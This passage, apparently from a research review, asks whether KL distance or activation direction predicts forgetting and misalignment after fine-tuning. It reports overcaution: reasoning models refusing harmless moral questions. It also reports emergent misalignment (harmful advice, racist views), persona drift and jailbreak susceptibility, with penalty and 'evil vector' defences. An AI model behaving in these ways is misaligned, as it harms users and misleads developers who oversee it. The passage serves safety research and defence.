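| 0.0001 | 6.35 | 1.39 |

Forward KL keeps rising because it averages over the baseline's answers, whereas reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers and levels off once the baseline's have become rare. This makes forward KL the natural choice for detecting lost behaviour. However, Shenfeld and colleagues' theory of RL concerns reverse KL. They prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards finds the perfectly accurate model with the lowest reverse KL from the baseline. The proof helps explain why RL stays close to the baseline, but not why forward KL should predict forgetting.

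KL separates training methods best when they differ greatly. It distinguished GRPO from SFT in nearly every comparison above, but did poorly at ranking SFT against Self-SFT. It is therefore likely to be less useful to a developer choosing between two similar SFT datasets.

A model that trains on its own answers can still move far from the baseline and forget a lot, so the distance has to be measured, not inferred from the method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, in which a model writes its own answers and then learns, token by token, from a copy of itself that is given extra feedback. After training on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, one SDPO model scored 9.93% on tool use, compared with 48.90% for the baseline. Training with GRPO left scores above the baseline in every category. Wang and colleagues link SDPO's forgetting to larger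 changes in the model's weights and responses.

The similarity between the old and new tasks also affects forgetting. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the texts of different tasks and compared it with the change in performance after SDPO. Performance mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to the training task or very different from it, and fell most on tasks in between. After one SDPO run on mathematics, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.94% to 55.87%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit.

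Fine-tuning can improve performance on one task and reduce it on another, which is a problem for any prediction based on a single KL value. One SDPO run on mathematics raised the tool-use score from 48.90% to 53.31% and lowered the GPQA score by 7 points. The KL on mathematics prompts is the same for both changes.

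## Changes in safety and values: distance or direction

Besides making a model forget, fine-tuning can give it harmful tendencies that the baseline almost never showed. The direction of the change may matter more than its size, because a model could move a long way from the baseline and stay safe, or move a short way towards giving dangerous advice.

### An example of emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers suggested self-harm, and others expressed racist or sexist views.

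Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with several kinds of bad advice. For the medical version, a language model wrote innocent questions, each with good and subtly harmful answers. Kaczér and colleagues used SFT with LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 of the harmful answers, then gave it 24 general, open-ended prompts (eight questions in three formats each). An answer counted as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence.

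Kaczér and colleagues found that training a model on harmful medical answers raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 19.75%. A copy trained on good medical answers gave no misaligned answers. The amount of training therefore can't explain the misalignment, but distance from the baseline still might. The baseline model probably gave the harmful answers a lower probability than the good ones, so learning them would have moved it further. The study doesn't report how far either copy moved.

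### Limiting the distance during training

If misalignment depends on distance, keeping a model close to its baseline should prevent it. Such an experiment is a better test of cause than a correlation, because the researcher changes the distance instead of only observing it. Kaczér and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that SFT minimises:

SFT loss + λ · KL

The KL term compares the fine-tuned and baseline models' output probabilities on the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In other runs, they penalised the squared Euclidean distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, with λ at 0.1 for KL and 1.0 for activations:

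| Training data | Before training | Plain SFT | KL penalty | Activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.08 | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 |
| Bad legal advice | 0.08 | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 |
| Bad medical advice | 0.08 | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 |
| Bad security advice | 0.08 | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by just over 90% on all four datasets. In a larger model with 32 billion weights, the reductions ranged from 86% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single run.

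The activation penalty had almost no effect, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. It also left the rate of bad medical advice almost unchanged, at 51.27% compared with 51.73%. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the activations close to the baseline model's, or the activations may have stayed close while the behaviour changed. We can't tell which without the distances, so the result is weak evidence against activation distance as a predictor.

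The KL penalty also made the models worse at what their training data taught. For the medical data, the trade-off looked like this:

| Strength of KL penalty (λ) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

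Setting the penalty to 0.03 halved general misalignment, but the model gave as much bad medical advice as before. For insecure code, the same setting reduced general misalignment even more, from 4.01% to 0.54%, and the model still gave misaligned answers to half of the coding questions. Raising the penalty to 0.3 brought general misalignment down to the baseline's level on every dataset, but at that setting the models learned little of what was in the data.

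Developers would not normally want a model to learn bad advice, so Kaczér and colleagues also tried harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "4 + 2" meant 4 times 2. Plain SFT reached 30% accuracy when plus and times were swapped, and 34% to 38% on two harder versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at the baseline's 0% to 1% on all three.

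The same penalty did not lower the score on questions about Faroese texts. The baseline model scored 0%, plain SFT reached 41.60% and SFT with the penalty reached 44.55%. A KL penalty can therefore block one large change in behaviour and allow another. This may be because KL depends on how unlikely the new answer was under the baseline model, not on whether the answer is harmful. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a reverse KL of about 5.9 nats, if the other answers keep their relative proportions. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 gives only 0.8 nats. In the Faroese test, the answers appear in the text, so the baseline may already have given them some probability.

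In RL on school mathematics, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy more. A smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% accuracy without a penalty and to 88% with λ at 0.1. With λ at 1.0, it fell from 66% to 61%.

### Persona drift and jailbreaks

Fine-tuning on correct and harmless data can also affect a model's apparent values. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods using the same data, LoRA settings and number of training tokens. In their main tests, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then measured how often the model chose answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy (the "Dark Triad").

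With plain SFT, the model chose these answers more often after 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens. With a KL penalty, it showed no statistically significant drift at any point. This agrees with the results on emergent misalignment and extends them to training data that contained nothing harmful.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also say that KL penalties substantially reduce vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but their average results contradict this. Averaged over five kinds of jailbreak and all amounts of GSM8K training, the success rate was 11.5% with the KL penalty, the highest of all six methods, and 8.5% with plain SFT. On the other three datasets, the difference between the KL penalty and SFT was within the margin of error. The average may hide a benefit late in training, since they report that vulnerability to one of the jailbreaks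 grew more slowly with the penalty. Still, a developer who relied on the persona test would have reached the wrong conclusion about average vulnerability to jailbreaks.

ORPO, which combines SFT with comparisons between safe and unsafe answers, also prevented significant persona drift, even though it doesn't use the baseline model's probabilities. A model can evidently keep its persona without an explicit limit on distance, although this training may keep it close to the baseline anyway. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't report distances for any of the methods. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so it isn't clear how much closer to the baseline it kept the models.

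### What a successful penalty proves

The penalty experiments support a limited version of the claim that a small distance guarantees a small change. When a strong KL penalty kept a model's outputs close to the baseline's, general misalignment also stayed close to the baseline's. But setting a safe threshold from this result would require knowing the KL that the models reached. With the milder penalty of 0.1, the medical model was still about 20 times as likely as its baseline to give a misaligned answer.

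A KL penalty also slows learning, which might explain some of its benefit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. The runs that fitted the data better tended to be more misaligned. On 320 harmful prompts, the correlation between a run's training loss and its alignment score was 0.84. When one run had a lower loss than another, its alignment score was never more than 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. A penalty that stopped the model from learning should therefore reduce misalignment, whatever its effect on distance.

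Slower learning can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty of 0.03 halved general misalignment without reducing bad medical advice. The penalty seems to have affected the general behaviour first. The defence may not last, though. Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), which found that a small amount of further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again.

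A large distance doesn't necessarily imply harm. A penalty on all movement prevents harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and it kept the model from learning the swapped arithmetic symbols. The models trained with plain SFT did learn them, so they must have moved further than the penalty allowed, yet Kaczér and colleagues say that dataset doesn't cause emergent misalignment.

Adding 5% more training examples, all harmless, prevented most of the general misalignment while leaving the bad medical advice intact. The added examples excluded refusals and were chosen because already misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 1.48% of general questions and 52.35% of medical ones, compared with 19.75% and 51.73% after plain SFT. KL measured only on medical prompts could have put the two models about equally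 far from the baseline, although the plain SFT model gave misaligned answers to general questions 13 times as often.

The clearest evidence against using the size of a weight change to warn of misalignment also comes from Soligo and colleagues' 2026 study. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, general misalignment takes a smaller weight change to learn than misbehaviour confined to the training domain, and is also more stable. A warning based on weight distance would then rate a model that misbehaves only on medical questions as more concerning than one that misbehaves everywhere.

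### KL and trustworthiness in reasoning models

The studies of penalties don't report distances, but in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured KL in finished models. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models on toxicity, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, safety and questions about recent events. They report that the models with the largest KL tended to lose the most trustworthiness.

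They measured KL for three reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights, all compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One came from RL, one from SFT on written-out reasoning, and one from distillation, which here means training on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. The direction was KL(fine-tuned || baseline), the reverse of the one that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. The table sets these values beside each model's change in behaviour, in percentage points, when the prompts did not encourage bad behaviour:

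| | RL | Distillation | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on toxicity prompts | 345.65 | 357.40 | 474.24 |
| Change in toxicity score | +11.66 | +11.36 | +28.42 |
| KL on moral questions | 19.28 | 26.59 | 409.57 |
| Change in refusals to answer moral questions | +46.40 | +49.80 | +100.00 |
| Change in stereotyped answers | +27.04 | +23.00 | −0.36 |

The moral questions were harmless, so refusing to answer them was a fault. The SFT model had the largest KL and the largest loss on both toxicity and refusals. This gives some support to the claim about ranking, especially because Kini and colleagues measured KL on the prompts where the behaviour was at risk.

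With only three models, though, the same model would rank first on both KL and toxicity a third of the time even if the two were unrelated. The RL and distilled models also had nearly equal results, and the RL model's developers started from the distilled model, not from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The comparison therefore has close to two independent points rather than three.

Results on stereotyping show that a model's distance from the baseline on some prompts can be a poor guide to its behaviour on others. The SFT model had moved furthest on all the prompts where Kini and colleagues measured KL, but its rate of stereotyped answers hardly changed, while the other two models' rates rose by more than 20 points. When the prompts encouraged prejudice, the SFT model again had the smallest increase. The study didn't measure KL on the stereotyping prompts, so this isn't a direct counterexample to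 the idea that distance predicts behaviour change. Still, a developer who had measured KL only on toxicity and moral questions would have expected the largest change in the wrong model.

The relation between KL and behaviour change also varied with the type of prompt. On moral questions, the SFT model's KL was 21 times the RL model's, and its rise in refusals was 2.2 times as large. On toxicity prompts, its KL was only 1.4 times as large, but its rise in toxicity was 2.4 times as large. Refusals can't exceed 100%, which explains part of the difference. Length probably matters too, because the KL values are totals for whole responses. The toxicity prompts asked for about 150 words, while the moral questions asked for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong".

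A small change to the prompt could reverse the ranking. When Kini and colleagues put five worked examples before each short moral question, the SFT model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 0%, while the rates for the RL and distilled models rose to 65% and 75%. The KL values in the table can't predict both results.

Some training that improves a model also produces a large KL. On questions about recent events, the KL between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version was 13.35, higher than the 8.47 for the RL model and 12.27 for the distilled one. KL also doesn't measure the direction of a change, and training can move the same behaviour either way. Averaged over models of several sizes, SFT raised the refusal rate on questions about events after the models' training from 25% to 77%, while distillation lowered it to 8%. Distillation raised toxicity in the 1.5B model but lowered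 it by 17 points in the 7B model.

### Finding a direction for misalignment

A measure of direction needs a reference, such as a vector in the model's activations that corresponds to misaligned behaviour. Researchers usually find one by subtraction, as they do for refusal:

d = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

If the misaligned answers have activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the aligned answers have (0, 1) and (−2, 1), the averages are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The difference between them, d, is (4, 0). Its second coordinate is 0 because that coordinate is the same in both groups. With real answers, the two groups must be similar in topic and style, or d will also contain those differences.

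Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether such a vector affects behaviour. Adding it to the original model's activations made that model give misaligned answers. Subtracting the part of each activation that lay along the vector removed most of the misalignment from a misaligned model. A vector from one fine-tuned model also worked on models trained with other datasets, so different kinds of harmful data seem to push a model in a similar direction.

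Kaczér and colleagues used a related vector during training. To find it, they had the model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful. They kept only the questions on which both instructions had worked, then subtracted the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil answers. They added a multiple of this "evil" vector to the model's activations throughout SFT and removed it afterwards. Because the added vector already made harmful answers more likely, the weights had to change less in that direction to fit the data.

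This reduced general misalignment by 97% on average, slightly more than the KL penalty did. It did not stop the models from learning the swapped arithmetic symbols, on which the KL penalty had blocked all progress:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions after medical training (%) | Accuracy with plus and times swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 19.75 | 30.00 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 0.00 |
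| Evil vector added during training | 0.17 | 34.88 |

This comparison is good evidence that direction matters. The KL penalty opposed every change in the outputs, while the vector targeted one kind of change and left the model free to make others. But using the vector also reduced what the models learned from the legal, medical and security data, and at the strength used here it lowered accuracy from 66% to 38% in RL on school mathematics.

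### Three updates of equal length

A two-dimensional example shows why direction can matter so much. Suppose that an activation is (−3, 4) and that its first coordinate is the trait score, which determines how likely the model is to give a misaligned answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The score of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%. Three changes of equal length then have very different effects:

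| Change in activation | Length | New score | Probability of a misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | −6 | 0.2% |

In general, the score changes by the length of the change in the activation times the cosine of the angle between that change and the trait direction. For a random change in an activation with 4,096 coordinates, that cosine is typically about 1/64. A random change of length 3 would alter the score by only about 0.05, and it would need a length of about 190 to have the same effect as (3, 0).

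Training on harmful examples can concentrate the movement in the few directions that matter, which is another reason not to apply thresholds from noisy models to fine-tuning.

A natural predictor is therefore the signed part of the activation shift that lies along the trait direction, which is the shift's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between such shifts and how much of the trait fine-tuned models show. This measure can also distinguish an increase in the trait from a decrease, which no distance can do.

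The main objection is that the developer must already know which trait to look for. Finding an evil direction takes examples of evil answers, and that direction may not reveal that the model has become more sycophantic or started to leak private information. Domingues and colleagues' results make this a practical concern, because models with identical overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly on particular behaviours. A developer could prepare a list of directions, but it would leave out any side effect nobody anticipated. Measuring overall distance at least doesn't require anyone to name the behaviour beforehand.

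### Traces of the training data

Researchers can examine a shift without choosing a trait first. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cited earlier, also amplifies the difference in activations and adds it back to a model. The model then writes text that resembles the fine-tuning data, which often reveals the topic.

Knowing the topic can help a developer decide what to test, such as medical questions if the text is full of medical advice. But the topic doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the change is harmful. Training Qwen on good or bad medical answers would probably leave medical traces in both cases, yet the copy trained on good answers gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, while almost 20% of the other copy's answers were misaligned. A trace could also be strong because the training texts were all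 alike.

### Forecasts before training

All the measures so far require a fine-tuned model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also tested a forecast from the starting model alone. It ran a set of test questions through the model before any harmful training, and recorded the activations for each question. It then described each question by how strongly its activation pointed along 150 randomly chosen activations:

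strength along direction j = (a · dⱼ)²

where a is the question's activation and dⱼ is one of the 150 vectors. A regression used these numbers to predict the alignment score of the model's answers after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the R² was between 20% and 50%. Shuffling the scores at random almost never produced a result as good.

This predicts which questions will bring out misalignment in a given fine-tuned model, but not which of several fine-tuned models will be the most misaligned. A developer could use it to choose test questions after deciding to train, but not to decide whether a dataset is safe. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that scores on the same questions vary between harmful datasets, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

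The training data must therefore be part of any forecast about a particular run. One possibility is to compare the training prompts with the test questions inside the starting model, much as tangent-space overlap compares training examples with other inputs using gradients. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* did this in three steps:

1. Find the main directions in which the training prompts' activations differ from their average.
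2. Subtract the same average from a test question's activation, and calculate what fraction of the remaining length lies within those directions. If the training prompts vary only along the first axis and the remainder is (3, 4), the fraction is 3/5, or 0.6.
3. After fine-tuning, check how closely the shift in the test question's activation matches the shifts in the training prompts.

Questions with a larger fraction before training shifted more like the training prompts. With last-token activations and 128 directions from the training prompts, a fitted curve had an R² of 0.84 at the middle layer, compared with 0.03 with random directions. The R² was 0.26 at the final layer, and averaging activations over all the tokens of a prompt lowered it to 0.25 at the middle layer.

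This test measured a shift in activations, so a high R² doesn't show that overlap predicts harmful answers. The overlap measure also leaves out the training answers, although the good and bad medical datasets differed mainly in their answers. Two datasets with identical prompts would have the same overlap with the test questions, even if one contained safe answers and the other dangerous ones. The method could at best forecast where a change will spread, and the developer would need to look at the training answers to tell what sort of change to expect.

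Checking that the training answers look good doesn't rule out misalignment either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the answers readers rated highest or those they rated lowest. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the high-rated ones caused some.

Datasets can also be similar in different ways. *Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) finds that a shared task matters more than a shared topic. Under a measure that mostly reflects vocabulary, a request to summarise a medical article could score as more similar to a request for medical advice, which shares its topic, than to a request to summarise a legal judgment, which shares its task.

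A measure that works in one setting may fail in another. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), one measure of data similarity had a positive correlation in one setting and a negative one in another. A developer who relied on the first result would have ranked the datasets in the wrong order in the second setting. Before using such a measure to choose training data, the developer would need to fine-tune and test a few models in the same setting to find out whether the correlation is positive or negative.
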